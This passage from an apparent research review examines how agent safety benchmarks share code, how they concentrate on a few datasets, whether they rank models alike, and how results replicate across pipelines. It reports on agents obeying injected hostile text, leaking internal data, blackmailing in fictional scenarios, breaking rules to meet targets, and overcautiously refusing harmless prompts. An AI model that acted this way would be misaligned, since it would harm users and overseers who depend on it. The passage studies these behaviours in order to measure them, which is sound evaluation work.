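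If a fault gets through, its effect depends on how the new benchmark treats runs that go wrong. If a borrowed task crashes before the agent meets the danger, SkillSafetyBench would probably count the run in the agent's favor. In one run with GPT-5.5, the model provider's safety filter interrupted the work before the agent had produced anything, and the benchmark recorded that the attack was not observed. A crash in the build repair task could produce the same misleading result in up to 11 cases.

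Vijayvargiya and colleagues exclude runs that fail before the agent reaches the dangerous point from their rates of unsafe behavior. Between 35% and 49% of tasks failed this way, depending on the model, typically because the agent had trouble with web navigation, logging in or using a tool. A defect in the borrowed websites would therefore shrink the sample rather than make agents look safer, though it could also bias the sample if it affected some kinds of danger more than others. Zhou and colleagues have a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs in which a technical failure or missing records prevent a reliable judgment, so broken tasks are at least visible.

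To show that a fault has spread, researchers have to find it in both benchmarks and measure its effect on the results, preferably by fixing it and rerunning the tests. Knowing which benchmarks were built from earlier ones narrows the search. It helps less with finding blind spots that separate teams developed without copying, like the mistakes that Knight and Leveson's students made independently.

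### Similar designs without shared code

The survey by Li and colleagues suggests that such blind spots are common. They write that agent safety benchmarks "have developed largely independently", but many of the 40 they classified have similar designs. Of the 40, 34 test agents in sandboxed simulations rather than in containers with real tools or on live systems. In 26, the agent has only a small, fixed set of tools, and 28 grade by rules. The main metric in 12 is the attack success rate or a variant of it. Another limitation is that 24 measure only safety, so an agent that refuses to do anything could get a perfect score on them.

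These findings are compatible because teams that share no code can still make the same design choices. Simulated tools are inexpensive and cannot hurt anyone, rule-based grading is consistent, and attack success rates are easy to explain. Two teams that write their graders separately are unlikely to make the same typing error, as they might if one copied the other's code, but they may well leave out the same rule.

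Six of the 40 benchmarks focus on an agent's memory or stored knowledge. All six run in a sandbox, have an attacker plant something harmful, and check whether the agent takes a particular bad action. None of the 40 tests what happens when an agent's software shortens a long conversation to save space and drops a safety instruction, which can happen without an attacker. Li and colleagues point to a user who told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete an inbox.

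The gap is wider for robustness, which for Li and colleagues includes whether an agent behaves just as safely when someone rewords a request and whether one early mistake leads to a series of others. Seven benchmarks touch on it, but none focuses mainly on it. An agent could therefore do well on all 40 and still behave dangerously when a user phrases an ordinary request unusually.

The counts are not exact. Li and colleagues place AgentDojo among the four benchmarks that use containers with real tools or equivalent isolation. But Debenedetti and colleagues describe its inbox, calendar and other applications as data objects in a program, and its tools as Python functions that read and change them. That sounds more like a sandboxed simulation, which would raise the number of simulations from 34 to 35. The first author also made the initial judgments about which risks each benchmark covers,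 and the team used AI models to look for discrepancies. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this is no substitute for a second person doing the work independently. But a few corrections would hardly change the overall pattern.

"Largely independently" also needs some qualification. SafeAgents, one of the 40, studies teams of agents by running them on four existing benchmarks, and two of those, AgentHarm and Agent Security Bench, are also among the 40. OpenAgentSafety and SafePro, also on the list, both use OpenHands agents. The count of 40 therefore overstates the number of separately built tests, though the survey does not establish by how much.

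Li and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on a common set of 8 to 10 benchmarks covering every category of risk and build a shared framework with interchangeable environments. This would fill some of the gaps left by similar designs and make scores much easier to compare. More of the field's results would also depend on the same code, so a bug in the framework could affect tests that currently share no code.

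## How machine learning research concentrates on a few datasets

Li and colleagues recommend a common set of benchmarks, a practice with a long history in machine learning. After the "AI winter" of the 1980s, a slump in funding and confidence, government funders introduced shared tests to judge the research they funded. Shared datasets have been central to the field ever since. A dataset here is a fixed collection of inputs with correct answers, such as photographs and the names of the objects in them. Because researchers name the datasets they use, others can measure how far a field converges on the same ones without being forced to.

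### Counting uses

Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, measured how concentrated dataset use was in machine learning research from 2015 to 2020, before the first safety benchmarks for language-model agents. Their data came from Papers With Code, a public catalogue that linked papers to datasets and to tasks such as face recognition or translation. Volunteers entered tasks and datasets by hand, and software then searched for other papers that used them. The analysis of concentration covers 26,691 papers, 2,063 datasets and 133 tasks.

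For each task, they calculated the Gini coefficient, a measure that economists use for income inequality. Here it is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally often and 1 if they all use the same one. Suppose a task has four datasets, and papers use one of them 28 times and the other three 4 times each. These form six pairs. Three pairs differ by 24 uses and three by none, so the average difference is 12. The average number of uses per dataset is 10. The Gini coefficient is the average difference divided by twice the average use, or 12/20 = 0.60. (This version includes the small-sample correction that Koch and colleagues applied.)

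By 2020, the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they estimated a rise of 0.113 since 2015. The trend was weaker in natural language processing, and whether concentration rose there depended on the statistical model.

Researchers also often tested their methods on datasets made for other tasks. In the median task, these borrowed datasets accounted for 57.8% of use. The median was 71.9% in computer vision but only 27.4% in natural language processing. Purpose-built datasets made up 62.5% of the distinct datasets in the median task, but researchers used them less. Only 7.49% of image generation papers used datasets made for that task.

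Datasets introduced by twelve institutions accounted for more than half of 43,140 recorded uses, going by the last author's affiliation. Under a looser rule for what counts as a use, the number of institutions fell to nine.

The catalogue covered only 58.9% of the papers from ten leading conferences, but those papers had received 89.3% of the citations, so the missing ones were mostly less influential. Koch and colleagues avoid calling most of these trends good or bad. Shared datasets make results comparable and spare poorer institutions the cost of collecting data.

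### Too much sharing and too little

Later studies also find concentration, though they measure it differently. *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem* (Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez, 2025) scored the influence of each benchmark in a registry of language-model benchmarks by its citations and its stars, which are bookmarks from users of the code-hosting site GitHub. Three countries produced 83% of the benchmarks, and the Gini coefficient for influence was 0.89. The 0.89 can't be compared directly with the earlier 0.60, because people can cite or bookmark a benchmark without running it. Usage counts for newer benchmarks in *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) are also very uneven. For example, the software engineering benchmarks SWE-Bench and SWE-Lancer have counts of 57 and 3.

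Research on satellite images has the opposite problem. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models* (Corley, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) found 401 benchmarks in 152 papers. The three most popular accounted for only 10.6% of evaluations, and 35% of papers used none of the top ten. Even when papers reported on the same model, benchmark and general procedure, their results differed by at least five points in 18.7% of cases. One model scored 30.1 in one paper and 62.2 in another. Corley and colleagues recommend a single shared evaluation program, much as Li and colleagues do for agent safety.

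The Gini coefficient in this fragmented field was 0.51, not far below the median that Koch and colleagues found, so a moderately high value can occur in very different situations. In the example with four datasets, the most popular one accounts for 70% of all uses, and a fault in it would affect most of the field. No satellite benchmark is used nearly that widely. To judge how far a fault could spread, readers need both the coefficient and the share of results that depend on each dataset.

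### Six winners

A field's choice of tests affects which methods look best. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared the average scores of about 55 language models on every possible set of four tasks from the eight in SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Six different models had the highest average on at least one of the 70 sets.

If the field had agreed on one of those sets, it would have seen only one winner, and every later paper using that set would have seemed to confirm the result. Reviewers add to the pressure to use the same datasets by asking for results on familiar benchmarks, whether or not these suit the method. However, the number of winners doesn't show how far apart the six models were, and if they were nearly tied, the choice among them hardly mattered.

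Dehghani and colleagues also point out that the tasks in an average can overlap. Two tasks in an image benchmark use the same pictures, one for counting objects and the other for judging distance, so the average gives those pictures extra weight. The AgentDojo average that counted both Workspace and Workspace Plus gave extra weight to office work in the same way.

### Where ImageNet's categories came from

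Usage counts do not show whether a popular dataset has faults or how it acquired them. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *Bringing the People Back In*, therefore proposed writing "genealogies" of datasets, histories of who made them, from what materials and for what purpose. They argue that once a dataset is established, researchers tend to forget the choices behind it and treat it as neutral. They compare such datasets to the fruit fly, which biologists favor because it is cheap and easy to handle, although what they learn from it may not apply to other organisms.

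Their main example is ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labeled images that became the most important benchmark in computer vision. *Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) describes how Fei-Fei Li's team built it by taking categories from WordNet, a database of English words begun in the 1980s, collecting matching pictures through search engines, and paying online workers to check them. *On the Genealogy of Machine Learning Datasets* (2021), by members of the same group, argues that accounts of such datasets tend to hide some of this labor.

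ImageNet inherited racist and sexist terms for people from WordNet. Its creators later removed many of these labels, but that did not fix other datasets built from WordNet. Vinay Uday Prabhu and Abeba Birhane found the WordNet categories in several widely cited image benchmarks, and MIT withdrew one of them, Tiny Images, as a result. The case shows that one fault can reach several benchmarks through a shared source, but it does not show how much the offensive labels changed test scores.

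Some faults in popular datasets may hardly affect scores. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) discusses German Credit, a set of bank customer records that researchers have used since 1994 to test programs that predict bad debts. Its documentation mixed up or misdescribed the codes for eight variables, so that customers who rented their homes appeared to own them. A corrected version came out only in 2019. The mistake would mislead anyone who studied why a program rejected a customer. But a program that treats the codes as unordered categories would make the same predictions, and so be just as accurate, whatever the codes were called.

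### Safety benchmarks and working code

A more recent study, *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), is closer to agent safety. It covers 31 safety benchmarks for language models from November 2022 to November 2024. Thirteen concern hallucination, where a model presents falsehoods as fact; 12 concern jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training; and 6 concern prompt injection. For comparison, the team collected 382 papers on the same topics that did not introduce a benchmark.

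Two researchers separately tried to run the code for each benchmark, with a limit of four hours. Only 12 of the 31 benchmarks (39%) ran without changes, or 44% of the 27 that had a public code repository. The most common obstacles were mismatched software library versions and file paths that did not exist on the researchers' machine.

Chu and colleagues studied what makes a benchmark popular, using citations per day as their main measure of adoption. Citations per day had a correlation of 0.71 with the most prominent author's h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers a researcher has written. Benchmarks with code that testers could run also had significantly more citations per day than those without accessible code. Code quality, measured with automatic checks of style, complexity and maintainability, had no significant association with adoption.

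The evidence that working code matters is limited. Benchmarks with code that ran differed significantly from those with no accessible code, but the comparison with benchmarks whose code did not run was inconclusive. The study covered only 27 repositories, so it could also have missed a modest effect of code quality. The automatic checks did not assess whether a benchmark detects unsafe behavior, so their results do not show how good a test it is or whether it has a large blind spot.

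Still, there are good reasons to expect working code to draw a field to one platform. The testers needed about two hours on average to debug and execute even the code that ran. Once a team has a platform running, adding another benchmark for it usually takes much less work than setting up a new platform. Benchmark authors who want users therefore have a reason to write for the platform most teams already have, and each new benchmark gives other teams more reason to install it. Inspect, which has 200 ready-made evaluations, is well placed to benefit. Apollo's decision to give up its own framework suggests that specialist evaluators respond to the same incentives.

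A popular platform may also improve faster, because more people find and fix its bugs. But this could make a platform dominant even if no one has compared how well it and the alternatives detect unsafe behavior. Neither Chu and colleagues nor Koch and colleagues measured whether this happens.

Poorly maintained code, by contrast, makes versions of the same test diverge. Of the 27 repositories, 21 used OpenAI's Python library, and 6 of these had problems related to a major change in the library. The two testers repaired the same failures in different ways. Two papers could therefore report results on the same benchmark after running noticeably different programs. Such differences might keep a fault in one copy from reaching the other, but they would also make the results harder to compare.

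### What to count for agents

Agent safety research probably concentrates on a few datasets too, since its authors face similar costs and the same reviewers, but how strongly is much less certain. In the older study, language research, which today's agents come from, borrowed datasets far less than computer vision did. Records of agent benchmarks built from earlier ones show that reuse occurs, but not how many published results depend on it.

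These studies also measure how much datasets are used, which has no simple relation to how many errors they contain. Heavy use means that a fault affects more results, but it also brings more people who might find it. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, review work that tested for errors directly. In several experiments, researchers removed part of the input from language tests, so that a person could do little more than guess the answers. Models trained on what remained still did well, so high scores on the full tests did not prove that a model understood the text, a problem that usage counts could not have revealed.

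This evidence is also limited because most of it concerns fixed datasets. Everyone who downloads the same version of a dataset gets the same examples, and an auditor can list the wrong answers. But an agent's environment responds to what the agent does. A broken tool in AgentDojo's simulated bank would affect only the agents that call it, and an auditor who replayed a few successful runs might miss it. The result also depends on the scaffold, the runtime and the grader, which a count of dataset names leaves out.

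The missing measurement for agent benchmarks is therefore the fraction of published safety results that depend on each shared part. Researchers could estimate it by taking a representative sample of evaluations from papers, AI companies' reports and government tests, and recording the benchmark and its version, the scaffold, runtime, environment, attack format and grader for each one.

Counting benchmarks is not enough to measure how diverse evaluations are. Suppose ten evaluations use five benchmarks, each twice. The Gini coefficient for benchmarks is 0 because each is used equally often. If four of the benchmarks share a runtime and the fifth has its own, eight of the ten results depend on the shared runtime, and the Gini coefficient for runtimes is 0.60.

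Chu and colleagues note that no central record tracks which benchmarks people run. *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a shared repository of evaluation results, could help fill this gap, but none of its 25 most-run entries is an agent safety benchmark. Six of its top seven have almost the same number of runs, between 4,574 and 4,662. A single leaderboard probably ran all six on the same models, in which case the counts reflect one organization's choice more than the field's habits. A record of agent evaluations would need to identify who ran each one, so that readers don't mistake a large batch from one team for independent adoption by many.

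## Whether agent safety benchmarks rank models alike

A company choosing a model for an agent may have safety scores from only one benchmark. That is enough if other benchmarks would rank the candidates in the same order. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether R-Judge, InjecAgent, AgentHarm and AgentDojo rank models alike. They ran up to 22 models, all released in 2024 or 2025, with each benchmark's official code and grader. Only five models have AgentDojo scores, which is too few for a comparison. Eighteen have valid scores on the other three benchmarks.

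### Rank correlation

The benchmarks use different scales, so it makes more sense to compare the order of the models than the scores themselves. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, replaces each score with the model's place in the ranking. If d is the difference between a model's places on two benchmarks, and n is the number of models, then without ties

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

The rank correlation between two benchmarks is 1 if they put the models in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if knowing one order doesn't help predict the other.

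In a small sample, one model can change whether two benchmarks appear to agree. From safest to least safe, AgentHarm ranks five of the models in the order Llama-3.1-8B, o3-mini, Nova-Pro, GPT-4o, Mistral-Large. R-Judge specificity, the share of safe runs that a model correctly labels safe, ranks them o3-mini, GPT-4o, Nova-Pro, Mistral-Large, Llama-3.1-8B. Llama's ranks differ by 4, GPT-4o's by 2, o3-mini's and Mistral-Large's by 1, and Nova-Pro's by 0. The squared differences add up to 22, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 132/120, or −0.10. Without Llama-3.1-8B, ρ for the other four models is 0.80.

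### Three rankings of 18 models

The table shows six of the 18 models, with each model's rank among all 18 in parentheses. Higher scores indicate safer behavior. The InjecAgent score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, and the AgentHarm score is one minus the average credit the model earned for completing harmful tasks.

| Model | R-Judge specificity | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
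| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 (18th) | 0.32 (17th) | 0.89 (1st) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.40 (15th) | 0.77 (11th) | 0.81 (2nd) |
| o3-mini | 0.97 (1st) | 0.87 (joint 6th) | 0.77 (4th) |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 (6th) | 0.94 (1st) | 0.42 (13th) |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.80 (5th) | 0.34 (16th) | 0.35 (15th) |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 (14th) | 0.81 (9th) | 0.24 (joint 17th) |

A different model ranks first on each of the three benchmarks, and the top model on AgentHarm ranks at or near the bottom on the other two. Wang and colleagues compared each pair of benchmarks using every model with scores on both. They found correlations of +0.30 between R-Judge specificity and InjecAgent, +0.02 between R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm.

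The choice of test cases probably does not explain these differences. When the team split each benchmark's cases into random halves, the scores from the two halves had an average correlation of at least 0.93. Each benchmark therefore ranks the models consistently, even though the rankings differ between benchmarks. However, the team ran each model only once per benchmark, so they could not measure how much the scores vary between runs.

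Some models' ranks also depend on how testers treat invalid answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer in only 116 of 300 InjecAgent cases, and its score of 0.32 covers just those. If testers count invalid answers as safe for every model, its score rises to 0.74 and it moves from 17th place to 13th.

In an early comparison of seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between recognizing safe behavior and refusing harmful tasks. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The 18-model result is also unstable, since leaving out a single developer's models can move it to as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39.

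The correlation between AgentHarm and R-Judge specificity is near zero across all 18 models, but recalculating it from the published scores without three of them gives about +0.7. Those three, Llama-3.1-8B, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B, take the top three places on AgentHarm but rank 15th or lower on R-Judge specificity. Dropping the worst-fitting models after seeing the results would raise almost any correlation, so this doesn't prove that the benchmarks mostly agree. It does suggest looking at these three models for the cause of the disagreement.

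One possible cause is excessive caution. An overly cautious model refuses harmful requests, which AgentHarm counts as safe, but it also labels safe runs unsafe, which lowers its specificity. Claude 3 Haiku fits this description, since in a separate test it refused 60% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The Llama models probably need another explanation, because no model except Haiku and o3-mini refused more than 15% of those prompts. The Llama models may have attempted harmful tasks and failed, which AgentHarm also counts as safe.

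### Always answering "unsafe"

These comparisons use specificity because R-Judge's official metric, F1, has a flaw. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall (the share of unsafe runs caught) and precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are correct). In the release that Wang and colleagues used, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, or 52.7%. A program that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.527, so its F1 is

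2 × 0.527 × 1 / (0.527 + 1) = 0.690.

Of the 21 models that gave usable answers, five scored lower than the program, between 0.30 and 0.57. All five could distinguish safe from unsafe runs to some extent, which the program cannot do at all. Statisticians already knew that F1 has this weakness, but the result shows how much it matters on this benchmark.

Two real models also look equally good at judging runs when compared by F1 alone. o3-mini labels 97% of safe runs correctly and has an F1 of 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B labels only 4% of them correctly because it calls almost everything unsafe, yet its F1, calculated from its other published scores, is also about 0.70. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, is 0.76 for o3-mini but only 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B, just above the 0.5 that a program would get by always giving the same answer.

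### Two tests that agree

Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with tests from outside the group. The closest match was between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test they built by combining 50 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark with three published jailbreak prompts. After removing the part of each ranking that scores on knowledge tests could predict, they found a correlation of +0.72 among 19 models.

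The strength of this link is uncertain. When the team recalculated it with different mixes of developers, 95% of the results fell between +0.17 and +0.97. Agreement is also expected, because both tests measure whether a model goes along with an openly harmful request. AgentHarm had a correlation of only +0.13 with a test of whether models avoid blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, so a good score on it is not a sign of general safety.

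AgentHarm used GPT-4o-mini as its grader and the jailbreak test used GPT-4o, both from OpenAI. If these graders make similar mistakes, the mistakes could account for part of the main correlation of +0.72. The team checked this with a Gemini model, whose grades for the jailbreak test ranked the models almost exactly as GPT-4o's did (ρ = 0.98). Replacing the AgentHarm scores with Gemini's count of refusals lowered the main correlation only slightly, to +0.67. Using graders from the same company therefore explains little of the agreement.

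### Four rankings at once

A few months earlier, Li and colleagues had run twelve newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench. ODCV-Bench has 40 scenarios that test whether an agent will break legal or ethical rules to meet a required performance target.

To measure the overall agreement they used Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W. Its calculation starts by adding up each model's places on all the benchmarks. If m benchmarks rank n models identically, the safest model has a total of m, the next 2m, and so on up to nm. If the benchmarks disagree, high places on some offset low places on others, and the totals lie closer together. Let S be the sum of the squared differences between the totals and their average. Dividing S by its value under perfect agreement gives

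W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)).

W is 1 when all the rankings are identical. When they are unrelated, it averages 1/m for m benchmarks (0.25 for four) rather than 0, because some models will do well on several benchmarks by luck.

Li and colleagues report W = 0.10 (p = 0.94) for the eleven models with complete results. They conclude that the four rankings are no more alike than random ones.

InjecAgent contributes almost nothing to this result because it barely separates the models. All 50 attacks failed against ten of the eleven models included in W, and one succeeded against Grok 4.20. The attacks succeeded 42% of the time against the twelfth model, Llama 4 Maverick, but W excludes that model because it has no AgentHarm score. The team had already switched to InjecAgent's stronger attacks because most models scored near zero on the standard ones.

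AgentHarm separates the models only a little better. Grok 4.20 has a harm rate of 74%, and the other ten have rates between 4% and 20%, based on 50 requests each. A second sample of requests could easily reorder those ten. This random error lowers W even if the benchmarks measure the same thing.

With so many ties, the formula also needs a correction. For every group of t tied models on a benchmark, m(t³ − t) comes off the denominator. Applied to the published scores, this gives

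W = 12 × 267 / 16,848 = 0.19.

The difference between 0.19 and 0.10 may come from rounding in the published table or from a different way of handling ties. It hardly affects the conclusion, since 0.19 is still below the average for random rankings.

### Which way the AgentDojo scores run

The AgentDojo scores are a more serious problem. Li and colleagues report that attacks succeeded 100% of the time against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning that each model obeyed the hostile text in all or nearly all of 250 runs. Grok 4.20, which does worst of the eleven models on each of the other three benchmarks, appears safest on AgentDojo, with an attack success rate of 40%.

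The team calculated the attack success rate as one minus the "security" score that AgentDojo reports in Inspect. This is correct only if a high security score means that attacks failed. In the original design, each attacker's goal comes with a security function that "checks whether the attacker goal has been met" (Debenedetti and colleagues), so a result of "true" would mean that the attack succeeded. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defense against prompt injection, describes the check the same way.

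The documentation for the Inspect version, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, is ambiguous about what security measures. It defines security as whether the agent avoided the attacker's goal, but adds "targeted attack success rate" in parentheses, which is the opposite. If the Inspect version reports the original value unchanged, one minus security is the share of attacks that failed. The attack success rate would then be 0% instead of 100% for GPT-5.4, and 60% instead of 40% for Grok 4.20.

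Other results make a reversal likely. The Inspect documentation lists attack success rates of 31.4% for GPT-4o and 8.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both older models, and Sakib and colleagues found a tool-output rate of 8.8% for Gemini-3-Flash. A rate of 100% would be surprising even for a fully obedient agent, because some of the attacker's goals take as many as twenty steps and the agent would probably get a few wrong.

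Li and colleagues argue that the 100% figures are real, because highly capable agents follow every instruction, including injected ones. This has some support from Debenedetti and colleagues, who found in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried. But the highest attack success rate in their main comparison of models was GPT-4o's 47.7%.

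Their other argument is that the banking, Slack, travel and office suites rank the models in much the same order. This cannot rule out a reversal, because the suites would still agree with one another if they all ranked the models backwards.

One result is evidence against a reversal. Llama 4 Maverick's published AgentDojo rate is 92%, which would become 8% if reversed. A rate of 8% would be odd for the model that did by far the worst on InjecAgent. It is unclear from the published descriptions whether the Inspect version flips the original value, so the AgentDojo scores are doubtful but not proven wrong.

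The conclusion depends heavily on the direction of the AgentDojo scores. Reversing them raises S from 267 to 784 and W from 0.19 to 0.56, a level that random rankings would reach only about 1% of the time. It also changes the sign of the strongest correlation between any two of the benchmarks. Li and colleagues found that models with a higher attack success rate on AgentDojo tended to break fewer rules on ODCV-Bench. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of models two benchmarks put in the same order, was −0.53, though it was not significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons. With the scores reversed, tau becomes +0.53, which would mean that models that resist hostile text also tend to break fewer rules under pressure.

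Even then, the agreement would depend partly on Grok 4.20, which would come last on all four benchmarks. The other ten models are all tied on InjecAgent, and W for those models on the remaining three benchmarks is 0.48. W would average 0.33 for three random rankings, and 0.48 could easily arise by chance with so few models.

If there is a mistake here, a single ambiguous definition would be enough to cause it, and other users of the Inspect version could make the same mistake. Their results would then agree with each other and seem to confirm that the strongest models are the easiest to hijack.

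### Safety scores and general capability

Safety benchmarks can also agree because they mostly measure general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) warned in *Safetywashing* that apparent progress on safety can be hard to separate from progress in general capability. Two benchmarks that mostly measure capability will rank models alike, and the second will add little information beyond a capability test.

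To see whether this applies to agents, Wang and colleagues measured general knowledge with MMLU, a set of exam questions on many school and university subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Across 20 models on R-Judge, MMLU scores had a correlation of +0.76 with F1 and +0.71 with balanced accuracy, but only +0.16 with specificity, although all three metrics are calculated from the same answers. F1 and balanced accuracy partly measure how well a model catches unsafe runs, and specificity does not. A small sample was misleading here too, since the correlation with specificity had been 0.85 for the first nine models.

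The relationship was just as uneven outside the benchmarks. The table shows how knowledge (MMLU and GPQA combined) correlated with three other tests before and after the team added more models. The team did not repeat the customer service test with the added models.

| Test | First set of models | Enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Completing customer service tasks | +0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
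| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 (21 models) | +0.34 (41 models) |

More knowledgeable models were better at their work, but not consistently safer. Both changes between the sets are small enough to be due to chance. Models with similar knowledge scores could behave very differently. In the blackmail and leak scenarios, o3-mini behaved safely in 99% of decisions, Grok 4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

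The warning from Ren and colleagues therefore seems to hold for some agent safety metrics, such as R-Judge's F1, but not for others. Exam questions are also an imperfect measure of an agent's abilities because they don't test planning or tool use. A measure that did might be more closely related to safety scores. On AgentDojo in 2024, models that could complete long tasks looked less safe because they could also complete the attacker's tasks.

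### Different rankings, same gaps

The results from Wang and colleagues show that scores from these benchmarks are not interchangeable, even without the doubtful AgentDojo scores. A company that chose among the 18 models by AgentHarm score would pick Llama-3.1-8B, which followed 68% of the InjecAgent attacks to which it gave a valid response. Both benchmarks can still be valid, because refusing a harmful user and ignoring a hostile instruction in a file are different abilities, and a model can have one without the other.

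Comparing benchmarks that test for the same danger would be more informative. InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for prompt injection, but neither study allows a good comparison of the two. Wang and colleagues have AgentDojo scores for only five models, while Li and colleagues have InjecAgent scores that are nearly all zero and AgentDojo scores that may be reversed. It is still unclear how closely two separately built benchmarks for the same danger agree in how they rank models.

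Benchmarks that rank models differently can still share blind spots. Li and colleagues ran four of the 40 benchmarks in their survey. None of the 40 tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when its software shortens a long conversation, so all four would miss that danger whether W is 0.10 or 0.56. Similarly, InjecAgent and AgentDojo both place their hostile text in tool outputs, so neither would reveal Gemini-3-Flash's weakness to hostile text in tool descriptions, however differently they rank models.

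## What happens when the tasks stay the same and the software changes

Two benchmarks usually differ in both tasks and software, so when their results disagree, it is hard to tell which is responsible. A cleaner test keeps the tasks and models fixed and changes only the software. Some of the difference in scores will still be due to chance. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending only on which run they counted.

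### Two institutes, twelve scenarios

In June 2026 the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026), which describes their joint test of whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Each institute wrote six scenarios, and both ran all twelve. In one of Singapore's scenarios, an assistant arranges a meeting with another company and emails everyone a summary of the previous meeting. The notes include a reminder to consider suing that company, and only colleagues inside the firm should receive that reminder.

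Three unnamed models attempted every scenario ten times at each institute, for a total of 720 runs. Yes-or-no criteria covered both correctness (whether the meeting was at the right time) and safety (whether outsiders received the internal note).

The institutes agreed on the scaffold's general design, then built their pipelines separately. Singapore used its own runtime, and Korea built on Inspect. Singapore's agents worked with mock or local tool servers, while some of Korea's connected to live services such as a real Slack workspace. In Singapore the simulated user talked to the agent directly, and in Korea the agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore stopped a run after 60 steps and Korea after 150 messages.

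| Scenarios | Model | Runs fully correct and safe, Singapore / Korea | Safety criteria met, Singapore / Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | A | 16.7% / 15.0% | 85.2% / 87.7% |
| Singapore's | B | 58.3% / 35.0% | 100.0% / 99.6% |
| Singapore's | C | 23.3% / 26.7% | 86.9% / 82.4% |
| Korea's | A | 21.4% / 20.0% | 86.9% / 83.8% |
| Korea's | B | 36.4% / 31.7% | 92.7% / 91.2% |
| Korea's | C | 19.2% / 18.3% | 84.6% / 80.2% |

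(For Model A on Singapore's scenarios, Baek and colleagues print 80.0% of safety criteria met in Singapore's pipeline, but their count of 242 out of 284 gives 85.2%.)

The largest gap in the share of fully correct and safe runs is Model B's on Singapore's scenarios, 58.3% in Singapore's pipeline and 35.0% in Korea's. Almost all of the gap comes from correctness. Model B handled data fully safely in all 60 of Singapore's runs and 59 of Korea's 60, but its work was fully correct in only 35 and 21, respectively. In the other five rows, the share differs by less than five points between pipelines, and on each set of scenarios the three models rank in the same order in both.

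The tests in Singapore and Korea also showed the same weakness. In one scenario, a pushy customer with a delayed laptop order asks for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent must not reveal. Models A and C met only 43% and 47% of the safety criteria in Singapore, and 58% and 57% in Korea. Model B met all of them in both countries.

However, the two institutes' safety percentages are not always calculated from the same criteria and runs. Both institutes excluded a safety criterion if the agent never reached the step where it could have gone wrong. For Model C on Korea's scenarios, Singapore excluded 2.5% of criteria for this reason and Korea excluded 19.1%. Singapore also excluded 17 runs that hit its limit, and Korea excluded none. Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with separately built pipelines, which is true of Model B's overall score but less so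 of the safety findings.

The replication was also only partly independent. The institutes shared the scenarios, the criteria and a fourth model, Model D, which both played the user and graded the runs. If the criteria did not cover a kind of leak, both pipelines would have missed it. Any consistent mistake by Model D could also have affected both sets of results.

### METR's move to Inspect

METR built a runtime called Vivaria in 2023 and replaced it with Inspect in January 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* reports what happened to its main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. METR compared five models on the 170 tasks of its earlier suite.

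| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

The models stay in the same order. To check for smaller effects, METR compared each model's score on each task under Vivaria and Inspect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed more than o3, in the opposite direction, but the change was not significant. Long horizons probably depend on a few long tasks, so a handful of lucky runs can change them a lot.

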